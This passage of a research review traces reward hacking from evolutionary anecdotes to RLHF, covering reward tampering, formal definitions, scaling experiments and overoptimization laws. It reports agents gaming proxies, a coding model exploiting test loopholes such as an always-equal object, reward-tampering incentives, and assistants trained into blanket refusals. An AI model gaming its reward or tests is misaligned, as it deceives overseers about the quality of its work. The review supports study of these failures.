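Everitt's group use a diagram to find out which agents have a reason to tamper. Arrows run from the agent's actions, through whatever those actions can affect, to its reward. An agent has an "instrumental goal" to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises the reward it observes. If no route from action to reward passes through the reward function, the agent gains nothing by altering that function. The diagram can only rule out a motive, because an arrow marks a possible influence that the agent may not use.

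Their running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, so at every step each diamond in the area should earn +1 and each rock −1. The program starts with these values swapped. Passing the user corrects them, but the agent can also flip either value by standing on a certain square. The rewards below assume a grid with one diamond and two rocks, all of which fit in the area.

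| How the agent chooses | What it does | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will observe | Sets both values to +1 and collects everything | −1 |
| Judges plans by its current reward function and plans for changes to it | Avoids the user and collects the rocks | −2 |
| Judges plans by its current reward function and ignores that it may change | Passes the user and collects the diamond | +1 |
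| Treats the user's correction as evidence of what the user wants | Goes straight to the user, then collects the diamond | +1 |

The first agent observes a reward of 3 per step, three times what the intended behaviour would earn.

In the older cases, experimenters nearly always repaired the score, the simulator or the data. The new approach leaves all three unchanged and changes only how the agent chooses. The results depend on assumptions that may fail outside a grid. One is that the reward function doesn't affect the world directly. This fails if other agents can read the reward function, because an agent may then want to rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. The analysis also concerns ideal agents. Everitt's group thought that the learning systems of the time mostly couldn't tamper seriously, but expected the problem to grow as systems became more capable.

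Later writers still use the term but disagree about what it covers. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists specification gaming, reward tampering and wireheading as three of six separate categories, while Everitt's group treats wireheading as a form of reward tampering.

### When one reward can stand in for another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, doubted that the line was sharp, because a reward function could in principle forbid tampering whenever its effects show up in the state of the environment. They offered the first formal definition of reward hacking, and it covers both kinds. Write *J*(*π*) for the total reward that a policy *π* can expect. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies *π* and *π*′ such that

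*J*_proxy(*π*′) > *J*_proxy(*π*) and *J*_true(*π*′) < *J*_true(*π*)

Switching from one policy, *π*, to another, *π*′, can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each room. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy (1 to 0) but lower on the true reward (1 to 2), so the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two choices of rooms in the opposite order from the true reward.

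That safety no longer holds if the robot can choose at random whether to clean each room. If its probability of cleaning the attic rises by 0.1 and its probability of cleaning the kitchen falls by 0.2, the proxy rises by 0.1 because it ignores the kitchen, while the true reward falls by 0.1.

This nearly always happens, according to the main theorem. The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, where rewards depend on the current state and action. The set of policies must contain an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy along with every slight adjustment of that policy's probabilities. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, they must rank its policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. When two rewards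 have different weights, some small change in policy nearly always raises one sum and lowers the other, and an open set includes such changes. The result still holds when the set is limited to policies that do well on the proxy, because those also contain an open set.

Skalse's group proved that some useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) showed that the proof is missing a condition, because it fails when the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) all lie on a single line. For example, if there are only two policies, a proxy that ranks them correctly is equivalent to the true reward, one that ranks them in reverse is hackable, and one that ranks them equal is useless. This small correction leaves the main theorem intact.

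By this standard, Sims's repaired walking score is as hackable as the one that produced towers. That supports Krakovna's view that patching never ends, but only in principle, because the theorem doesn't establish whether a search will reach the bad policy. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward is far from certain to produce hacking. Under their definition, a dishwashing robot's reward can count as hackable because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though a robot is unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes.

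*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory to the other main fault in the evolutionary record. It keeps the reward fixed and compares two models of how the world responds to actions, such as a simulator and reality. A similar theorem holds. On any set of policies that contains an open set, two models that rank the policies differently must reverse the order of some pair. This time there is no guarantee for finite sets. The paper cites the 1995 Sussex study of noise and the reality gap, so here the theory connects with evolutionary robotics.

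It also gives a bound on how far ahead an agent can safely plan. Let rewards run from 0 to 1 per step, let *δ* be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in any one step, and ignore reversals no larger than *ε*. The safe horizon, in steps, is

*H* = ½ · (1 + *ε* + √((1 − *ε*)² + 4*ε*/*δ*))

With *ε* = 1 and a model that is 1% wrong, *H* is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate raises *H* only to 101. The bound would not have helped Sims much, because a deterministic simulator that places a creature one millimetre off puts all the probability on the wrong state, so *δ* is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + *ε*. But the bound does show how far ahead a model of a given accuracy can safely plan, which Jakobi's conditions did not.

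### Making the agent stronger

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether a stronger search exploits a flawed score more. The evolutionary record contained no such test. For each task, they wrote a proxy reward and a "true" reward, then trained agents of increasing capability only on the proxy.

The agents controlled a few cars in simulated traffic, set distancing rules in a simulated Covid epidemic, flew a plane in the Atari game *Riverraid*, or gave insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. Of the nine proxies, some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the wrong thing, and one measured the right thing in too small an area.

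| Task | Proxies | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Covid | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| *Riverraid* | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood glucose | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The main test varied the size of the agent's neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In one traffic task, the goal was short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks merged the car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp instead. Average speed rose because most of the traffic was already on the highway, but the average journey became longer because the car on the ramp never arrived. Pan's group call such a sudden change in behavior a phase transition and warn that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller networks.

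They also strengthened agents in other ways. Longer training in *Riverraid* first raised and then lowered the true reward, though the proxy used there is not among the five failures in the table. Finer control of the cars and more testing for Covid also lowered the true reward, but the proxy reward hardly changed in those two experiments, so the decline is harder to explain as stronger optimisation.

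Some of the failures also depend on what one accepts as the true reward. In the glucose task, the proxy measured the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the cost of treatment to a patient who couldn't easily afford it. Larger networks reduced the risk and used more insulin, and many doctors would call that a success. The Covid agents failed because they imposed restrictions before the public saw much illness, which did political damage that the proxy left out. The traffic results are the most convincing, since hardly anyone would call it a success to leave a car waiting on a ramp forever.

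Pan's group then asked whether a program could flag bad agents by comparing their actions with a trusted agent's. They tried several detectors on 74 agents across five tasks. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

More recent work suggests that warning signs do exist, at least in language models. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a coding model on competition problems, rewarding it for passing incomplete tests that had three known loopholes. One trick was to return an object that compares as equal to anything. The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

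During training, the researchers regularly showed the model a finished solution and asked whether it was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how to get past them. The model got better at answering these questions before it began cheating often. Its scores predicted how much it would later cheat, even while it still rarely cheated. When the researchers blocked some loopholes, the model moved to the others. When they switched to the complete tests, the cheating stopped, but it returned quickly once they brought back the flawed tests. These results are better evidence about what happens after a repair than Krakovna's list could offer.

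More capable models don't always game their objectives more. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models from 2025 in small grid environments that safety researchers had designed in 2017 for simpler agents. In a miniature boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single rewarded tile and scored 12.7 on a hidden measure of real progress. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which reasons at length before acting, drove proper laps and scored 48.4, although nobody had told it the aim. The version of Qwen that doesn't reason at length scored −9.1 without an explanation of the task and 22.0 with one.

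However, the gap between visible and hidden reward widened when Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) directly on the visible reward. They attribute this to the models' initial competence. A model that can earn some reward immediately settles on that strategy before it discovers a better one, much as evolved towers that topple over crowd out creatures that crawl.

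### Judging a proxy by ordinary behaviour

Skalse's definition rejects almost every proxy, including ones that work. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how designers choose proxies. Designers picture ordinary behaviour and pick a measure that correlates with success there. For instance, high average speed correlates with short journey times when people drive normally.

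Their definition therefore needs a base policy, such as typical human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. This excludes both rewards that were never sensible proxies and results that are merely mediocre.

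The definition leads to a guarantee. Measure both gains over the base policy in standard deviations, and let *χ*² measure how far the new policy's situations and actions have moved from the familiar ones. Then, as long as the new policy stays within situations and actions that the base policy sometimes produces,

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) · (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) · *χ*²))

If *r* is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1.5 and *χ*² is 4, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.375. If the agent changed its behavior more to get the same gain, and *χ*² is 9, the bound drops to −0.375, so the true reward may have fallen.

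The drift penalty used in training on human feedback, described earlier, measures changes in the agent's choices. Laidlaw's group recommend measuring changes in the situations the agent reaches, because giving slightly less insulin at every step can leave the patient in a very different condition. The two measures are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer. The group tested several penalties, mostly on tasks from Pan's group. They reversed the rewards in the glucose task, making health the true reward and including the cost of insulin in the proxy. The table shows true reward, where higher is better.

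| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Covid | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty prevented hacking in every task. It achieved most of the possible improvement in the traffic and glucose tasks, but little of it in the Covid task. However, these are the best results over a range of penalty sizes. A designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the size that way and would have to rely on the theory's estimate.

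Later papers build on both definitions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls Skalse's definition particularly strict, and proves that its repaired proxy satisfies it when the only policies considered are a reference policy and the best policy for the repaired proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent against all the proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward, so that success doesn't depend on a particular proxy being right.

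### From low reward to real harm

Neither definition covers how bad the result will be. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most published cases of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually fix them. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, an agent that acts at random is safe. They imagine a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. An incompetent agent could do little damage because it couldn't get a change accepted.

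The proof assumes an agent that knows its environment and finds the best possible policy for its objective, which no existing system does. It also implies that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable results, so a designer needn't choose between a perfect objective and no agent.

Their later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), supplies a scale that runs from the value of the world if nobody deploys the agent down to the value of a world arranged without regard to human preferences. In the building game Minecraft, the lower end could mean replacing a city with randomly chosen blocks. A robot that breaks a vase falls just below the upper end, and an agent that undoes most of what people have built comes close to the lower end. Nearly all the evolved exploits would sit at the upper end, because a creature that topples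 in a simulator leaves the world unchanged.

### Old knowledge and new predictions

A sceptic could reply that most of this is old knowledge stated formally. Goodhart made the basic point in 1975, and the psychologist Donald Campbell gave a similar warning about social statistics in the same decade. Lehman's group advised experimenters to distrust every fitness function, without needing a theorem. Schoenauer and Sebag's warning about trusted measures and absurd candidates expresses the same idea as Laidlaw's definition, without the algebra. Pan's group wrote the flawed rewards themselves, so the flaws they found were hardly a surprise.

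The sceptic is largely right about the six causes and about hackability. If a theorem implies that nearly every proxy is hackable, a designer can't use it to decide which of two scores is safer.

The objection is weaker against the experiments. Pan's group could not have used Goodhart's law to predict which of their nine proxies would fail as the networks grew, and four of them did not fail. Correlation was not a reliable guide either, because agents hacked several proxies that correlated well with the true reward. The prediction that hacking grows with capability can be tested, and it sometimes fails, as it did in *Riverraid* and the miniature boat race. Laidlaw's theory predicted that penalising unfamiliar situations would work better than penalising unfamiliar choices, and it did in all four tasks where the two differ. The theory also favoured *χ*² over the usual KL measure, but KL did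 better in the Covid task. Everitt's analysis predicts that two agents with the same reward in the same grid will treat the user's correction differently. The evolutionary anecdotes did not allow such comparisons, because each described only one search, one score and any repair that followed.

The evolutionary researchers already had the means to test the kind of prediction that Amodei's group made in 2016. In 1994, Sims could have kept his original speed score, run populations of 30, 100 and 300 creatures, and counted the towers in each.

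## What language-model researchers cited when they met reward hacking

Five papers published between 2019 and 2022 shaped how developers train language models on human feedback, and their reference lists show which earlier work on gamed objectives the researchers acknowledged. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to continue stories and summarise articles. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained larger models to summarise and more closely supervised the people who judged the summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to instructions in general and produced InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning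 from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic built an assistant in much the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far training can raise a model's score from a reward model before its answers get worse.

The table shows whether each paper cites the 2016 safety paper by Amodei's group, anything by Krakovna on specification gaming, and the collection of evolutionary anecdotes by Lehman's group.

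| Paper | Word for the failure | 2016 safety paper | Krakovna | Anecdotes | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | no fixed term; models "exploit" labelers' habits | no | no | no | drift penalty, new labels during training |
| Stiennon and colleagues | over-optimization | no | no | no | drift penalty, closer work with labelers |
| Ouyang and colleagues | overoptimization | no | no | no | drift penalty |
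| Bai and colleagues | overfitting, "reward hacking" | yes | no | no | new labels and a new reward model about every week |
| Gao and colleagues | overoptimization | no | yes | yes | none adopted; they measured the failure |
| Cited by | | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | |

The two traditions are tied on this narrow count. The gaps aren't due to timing, because the anecdotes and Krakovna's list had both been public for more than a year when the earliest of the five papers appeared.

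All five papers cite some safety research, and four cite a 2018 proposal by Jan Leike and others to align AI agents by training reward models. Three cite safety work specifically on gamed objectives. Ouyang's group cite a 2021 catalogue of the ways language models can be misaligned, Bai's group cite the experiments by Pan's group, and Gao's group cite those experiments, Skalse's definition and several other papers. Only Gao's group cite evolutionary work on gamed objectives.

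Bai's reference list contains one more piece of evolutionary work. In 2014 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune, who all later contributed to the anecdote collection, evolved images that people could not recognise but that image classifiers labelled with great confidence. A network that had learned from examples scored the images, so the experiment resembles a language model exploiting a reward model more closely than Sims's creatures or Feldt's brake do. But Bai's group don't mention it when they discuss reward hacking. They probably cited it for the part of their paper on detecting requests unlike those in the training data.

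The wording around a citation shows how much a paper relies on it. Gao and colleagues call overoptimization a special case of specification gaming, say that earlier work has shown numerous examples, and cite Krakovna's 2020 essay alongside the evolutionary anecdotes. They take no experiment, measurement or remedy from the anecdotes. Bai and colleagues say that their failures can be viewed as an instance of reward hacking, and cite Pan's group for this. One sentence earlier, they cite the 2016 safety paper as an example of a general research proposal.

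### The same people on both sides

Authors can know a piece of work well and still not cite it. Each of these five papers shares at least one author with the 2016 safety paper, and four of that paper's six authors wrote at least one of the five.

| Paper | Authors who also wrote the 2016 paper | Other people from the safety catalogues |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano | thank Jan Leike |
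| Stiennon and colleagues | Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano | thank Alex Irpan |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Paul Christiano, John Schulman | Jan Leike is an author; thank Matthew Rahtz |
| Bai and colleagues | Dario Amodei, Chris Olah | Jack Clark and Catherine Olsson are authors |
| Gao and colleagues | John Schulman | thank Jan Leike |

Irpan and Olsson had each compiled one of the lists that preceded Krakovna's. Clark and Amodei wrote the report of the boat race, and Leike and Rahtz co-wrote the 2020 essay on specification gaming. Jacob Steinhardt, another author of the 2016 paper, helped write up the experiments that Bai's and Gao's groups cite. These teams very likely knew about specification gaming.

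Safety researchers and language-model researchers were therefore not separate groups at OpenAI and Anthropic in these years. Ideas passed between the two fields largely because a few people took them from one of their own projects to the next, and people seldom need a citation for that. The anecdote collection shares no authors with the five papers, so language-model researchers had to learn about the evolutionary record by reading.

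Some of the work on evolved systems did reach language-model researchers indirectly. Amodei and colleagues had used the evolved radio as an example in 2016, and each of the five later papers shares an author with that paper. Three of the five also cite a source that describes the radio. Bai and colleagues cite the 2016 paper, while Ouyang's and Gao's groups cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

Little about evolved systems reached language-model researchers by this route, however. None of the three groups cites the intermediate work for its evolved examples; Ouyang's and Gao's groups cite Bostrom on the risks of much more capable AI. The 2016 discussion of reward hacking used the circuits only as evidence that the problem is widespread. It mentioned none of the repairs that evolutionary researchers had tested, such as Jakobi's randomised simulators, so a reader who followed the reference would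 have learned that evolved systems also game their objectives, but not how researchers had tried to prevent it.

### Summaries that copied the article

These researchers' responses when something went wrong show more clearly what they drew on. Ziegler and colleagues started with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. For each summarising task, they collected 60,000 human judgements, in each of which a labeler picked the best of four summaries. They trained a reward model on these choices and then trained the language model to score well on it.

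The resulting models mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred the models' summaries to ones written by people in 96% of comparisons for Reddit and 84% for news. A program that returned the first three sentences of the source did better, beating the human summaries in 97% of comparisons for Reddit and 89% for news.

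Ziegler's group offer two explanations for the copying. Copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and the instructions told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The group checked 30 summaries from each dataset themselves and found 26 and 29 of them accurate, against 6 from each for the model before this training. But accuracy alone doesn't explain why people preferred copied sentences to a summary written by a person. The group suspected that labelers had been checking whether sentences appeared in the article instead of doing the slower job of judging the summary.

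Copying is a milder failure than that of the evolved program that "sorted" numbers by returning an empty list, since a copied summary can still be useful. But it is harder to fix. The researchers working on sorting could compare their test with what they wanted and see what was missing. For the summaries, human judgment was the test, and the reward model may have learned people's preferences quite faithfully. Even Ziegler and his co-authors agreed with one another on the best of four answers only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

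They had been collecting labelers' judgements continuously while the model trained, which made it hard to spot a careless labeler before the data had gone into the reward model. They recommended collecting judgements in large batches and retraining between batches, which Stiennon's group did the following year. The group also gave labelers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and regularly checked labelers' choices against the researchers' own. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other.

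In the 2019 paper, Ziegler's group also suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the assembly line. During the overnight run in which a reversed sign trained a model to write obscenities, the labelers were reading the text while the researchers slept. With such a mechanism, any labeler could have stopped the run.

### What the drift penalty does

Three of the five papers relied on the penalty for moving away from the original model. Ziegler's group and Stiennon's group both credit it to Natasha Jaques and her colleagues, who had used it to train networks that wrote music, with a reward based on music theory, and later networks that held conversations. Ouyang's group followed Stiennon's.

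The penalty works on each answer separately. If *π* is the model in training and *π*₀ the original, the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x* becomes

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* · log(*π*(*y* | *x*) / *π*₀(*y* | *x*))

A model that has become ten times as likely to give an answer pays 2.3*β* each time it gives it. One can work out the best possible policy under this rule. It gives each answer with a probability proportional to

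*π*₀(*y* | *x*) · e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*)

so the original model's habits still count, but the reward multiplies them.

Suppose the original model produces an odd kind of answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model scores it one unit above everything else. Ziegler's group scaled rewards so that one unit was one standard deviation among the original model's answers, and they set *β* to 0.1 for news summaries. The multiplier is then e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the odd answer would make up 69% of the best policy's output. With *β* at 1, the multiplier is only 2.7, and the odd answer's share rises only to about 3 in 10,000. Training usually stops well short of the best policy, which gives some extra protection.

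To show what happens without any penalty, the group trained a model to score well on a classifier that detected positive product reviews. The model's continuations of a story filled up with strings such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". The classifier had learned from real reviews, which don't contain cheerful nonsense, so it hadn't learned to give such text a low score.

The penalty therefore works well against answers that the original model would hardly ever give, but much less well against bad behavior the model already shows. GPT-2 sometimes copied sentences before any of this training, so the penalty for copying more often was small and did not prevent the summaries from degenerating into copied text.

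### Where the true reward starts to fall

Stiennon's group used human labelers to test how far they could optimise against a reward model before the results got worse. They trained a series of summarising models against one reward model, varying *β* so that some stayed close to the original model and others drifted far from it, and asked the labelers to compare the results with summaries written by people. Labelers liked the summaries more after light optimisation. With further optimisation, they liked them less, even though the reward model predicted continued improvement, and eventually its scores became anticorrelated with human preference.

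The same paper tested ROUGE, a standard automatic measure that scores a summary by its overlap with one written by a person. When the group selected summaries for high ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected with a reward model. ROUGE matched labelers' preferences about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained without human feedback, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the improved models. The reward model also undervalued some shorter summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

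Human judgements cost too much to plot such curves in detail, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, and treated its preferences as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90% of these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised language models against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

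The seismic team had used the same method in the 1990s, generating recordings from an artificial map so that they could score the true answer. They found a single failure, but Gao's group kept the flawed score fixed and intensified the search in small steps, which none of the earlier evolutionary studies had done.

They optimized for the score in two ways, reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-*n* is the selection step of an evolutionary algorithm, performed once and without mutation. In both cases they measured the drift from the original model as *d*, the square root of the KL term. For best-of-*n*, the KL term can be calculated directly as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using natural logarithms.

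If the original model's gold score counts as zero, the gold score after optimisation follows

*R*(*d*) = *d* · (*α* − *β*·*d*) for best-of-*n*

*R*(*d*) = *d* · (*α* − *β*·log *d*) for reinforcement learning

Here *α* sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and *β* sets how strongly it bends back down. This *β* is unrelated to the size of the drift penalty.

The formulas imply that under best-of-*n*, the true reward peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the peak comes at about 148 sampled answers and the gain disappears only at around 24 million, so a developer who samples somewhat too many answers loses little. Under reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1), and the gain is gone once *d* is about 2.7 times as large. Reinforcement learning can reach such distances by running for longer,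 because the model keeps moving away from wherever it was at the last step.

Gao's group chose both formulas by trying several against the data, which would normally be a reason for caution. But they settled on the best-of-*n* formula using results up to *n* = 1,000, and its prediction held when they extended the experiment to *n* = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

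Larger reward models were harder to game, and *β* fell smoothly as their size increased. More data also helped, but reward models of any size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance and the gap between proxy and true reward was about the same. Pan's group had found that some larger networks gamed their rewards much more. The results don't directly contradict each other, since Gao's group compared two models that differ in size by a factor of five, while Pan's networks varied by a factor of at least 100. Still, they suggest distinguishing a model's size from how strongly its training optimizes the score, two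 things that the word "capability" tends to conflate.

At any given distance from the original model, runs with the drift penalty had no higher gold scores than runs without it. The penalty only made training settle at a shorter distance, so it was equivalent to stopping early. The group warn that this result may depend on their settings. The result is also consistent with the later finding by Laidlaw's group that a penalty protected a chatbot. They compared penalised training with training that had no limit, and stopping early might have protected the chatbot too.

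### Why the curve turns down

Gao's group used David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of Goodhart's law to explain the shape. The classification describes four ways a proxy can diverge from a goal.

The mildest is ordinary noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality *X* plus an independent error *Z*, both normally distributed. Picking answers with high proxy scores then picks partly for quality and partly for lucky errors, and each extra point on the proxy is worth on average

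Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*))

points of true quality. If the errors vary half as much as the quality, measured by variance, that is two thirds of a point. Noise of this kind makes the proxy too optimistic, but the fraction is always positive, so it can't make the true reward fall.

The group think the true reward fell mainly because optimisation takes the model into kinds of answers that the reward model never saw in training. If longer answers were nearly always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit. They had seen models write very long answers when a short one was better. Sims's toppling towers show the same pattern.

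A third possibility is that a feature correlates with quality without causing it. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. The last possibility is that a model deliberately manipulates the proxy. The group thought their models were too weak to do this, and they advised against extrapolating the curves to systems that might do it.

The gold standard also hides part of the problem. It was a network trained on human choices, so if people reliably prefer something that only looks good, the network will score it highly too and the curves will show no failure. Gao's group acknowledge this and give the example of the robot hand that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. They cite OpenAI's own report of that case rather than a catalogue, which they didn't need because Christiano and others at OpenAI and DeepMind had run the experiment.

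Some later methods train the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that they fail in much the same way. Gao's reinforcement-learning formula closely fitted the rise and fall in answer quality, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. A language model can thus over-optimise human judgements even without an explicit score to exploit.

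*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats Gao's paper as its closest predecessor. It calls reward hacking a long-standing concern in AI alignment and cites four sources for this: the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines that pursue the wrong purpose, a 2017 paper by Leike and others, Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, and Skalse's definition. None of the four comes from research on evolved systems.

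### Fresh judgements every week

Bai's group found that their reward models were least reliable at high scores, and thought this was because the training data contained few answers that good. So they trained the best assistant they could, had people compare its answers, added those comparisons to the data, and trained a new reward model. They repeated this cycle roughly weekly for about five weeks.

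The improved assistant had more data and better settings, so the group ran a controlled comparison. They trained one assistant on about 44,000 comparisons of early answers, and another on the same number drawn equally from early, intermediate and recent answers. People clearly preferred the second, so the source of the judgements mattered as well as their number.

Gao's formula gives a rough idea of why this works. If *α* and *β* stay the same in every round and a total distance *d* is split equally among *k* rounds, the final true reward rises by

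*β* · *d* · log *k*

With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, again made-up values, one round stopped at its peak reaches a true reward of 1.36. Four rounds covering the same total distance would reach 3.24. Such gains can't hold in general, since the formula implies that ever shorter rounds would increase the reward without limit, and Gao's group expect it to break down before then. Using more rounds also doesn't reduce the noise. It helps only with the part of the error that comes from unfamiliar answers.

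Collecting new judgements doesn't help if people are asked the wrong question. At one stage, many of Bai's models answered every remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. To find weaknesses, the group had asked people to provoke the model and choose the more harmful of two answers. The resulting data showed what to avoid but had almost no examples of how to handle a difficult request well. A flat refusal scored near the top and was easy to learn. The group partly fixed this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, and planned to ask people to choose the best answer in future.

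The judges also often preferred answers that included web links, even when the links did not work. Retraining on new judgements, however often, would not remove this preference, because each new batch would contain it again.

### What the researchers said had guided them

At least four of the five groups name safety as a reason for their work. Ziegler's group present learning from human preferences in language as a step towards methods that could let people supervise much more capable systems. Stiennon's group say that concerns about misaligned AI partly motivated their methods. Ouyang's group expect alignment failures to have more severe consequences in the longer term, and Gao's group hope that their measurements will help to avoid dangerous misalignment.

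The influence extends to methods as well as motives, because human feedback was partly a remedy for gamed rewards. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues proposed training a model to predict the reward from occasional human evaluations, so that an agent could learn without constant supervision. The boat-race report later that year suggested human feedback as one way to avoid a badly chosen score. Ziegler's group explain that they wanted to train language models on tasks for which "programmatic reward functions are poor proxies for our true goals." Amodei and Christiano helped write both the Ziegler paper and the 2016 proposal, so the later work counts as drawing on the earlier with or without a citation.

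When researchers found that the new reward models could also be gamed, their fixes mostly came from elsewhere. The drift penalty came from research on music and dialogue. Batched labeling, chat rooms and checks on labelers were ordinary quality control. Stiennon's group limited the written summaries in their data to 24–48 tokens (words or parts of words) so that length would not be confused with quality. Bai's group adopted a weekly cycle because they had found that reward models were unreliable at high scores.

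Even the idea that a score becomes unreliable when models are optimised for it had a source in language research. Summarisation researchers had already trained models to maximise ROUGE, and in 2017 Romain Paulus and his co-authors warned that this could make the summaries worse. Ziegler's group quote the warning. Stiennon's group cite Paulus's work on ROUGE and a 2019 robotics paper on learned rewards as their two precedents for over-optimization. Neither comes from the safety catalogues or from evolutionary computation.

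Some of the fixes look a lot like those used with evolved systems. Bai's cycle resembles the transfer method of Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, with people in place of the real robot. Both take a limited number of hard-to-get measurements on the candidates that the search currently favours. But Bai's group don't cite the robotics paper, and their own results are enough to explain the idea. The resemblance more likely comes from both groups having the same problem than from borrowing.

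The documents suggest that, up to 2022, language-model researchers took their purpose and much of their method from safety research, largely through people who worked in both fields. Most of their fixes for reward hacking came from machine learning and ordinary engineering, and they took an example or two from the evolutionary record.

### Rewards computed by rules

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took a different approach when it trained a model to reason using mathematics and programming problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses the term "reward hacking" and explains that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. DeepSeek therefore used fixed rules to assign rewards for reasoning tasks. A program compared the final answer with the correct one or ran the generated code, and another rule checked the format.

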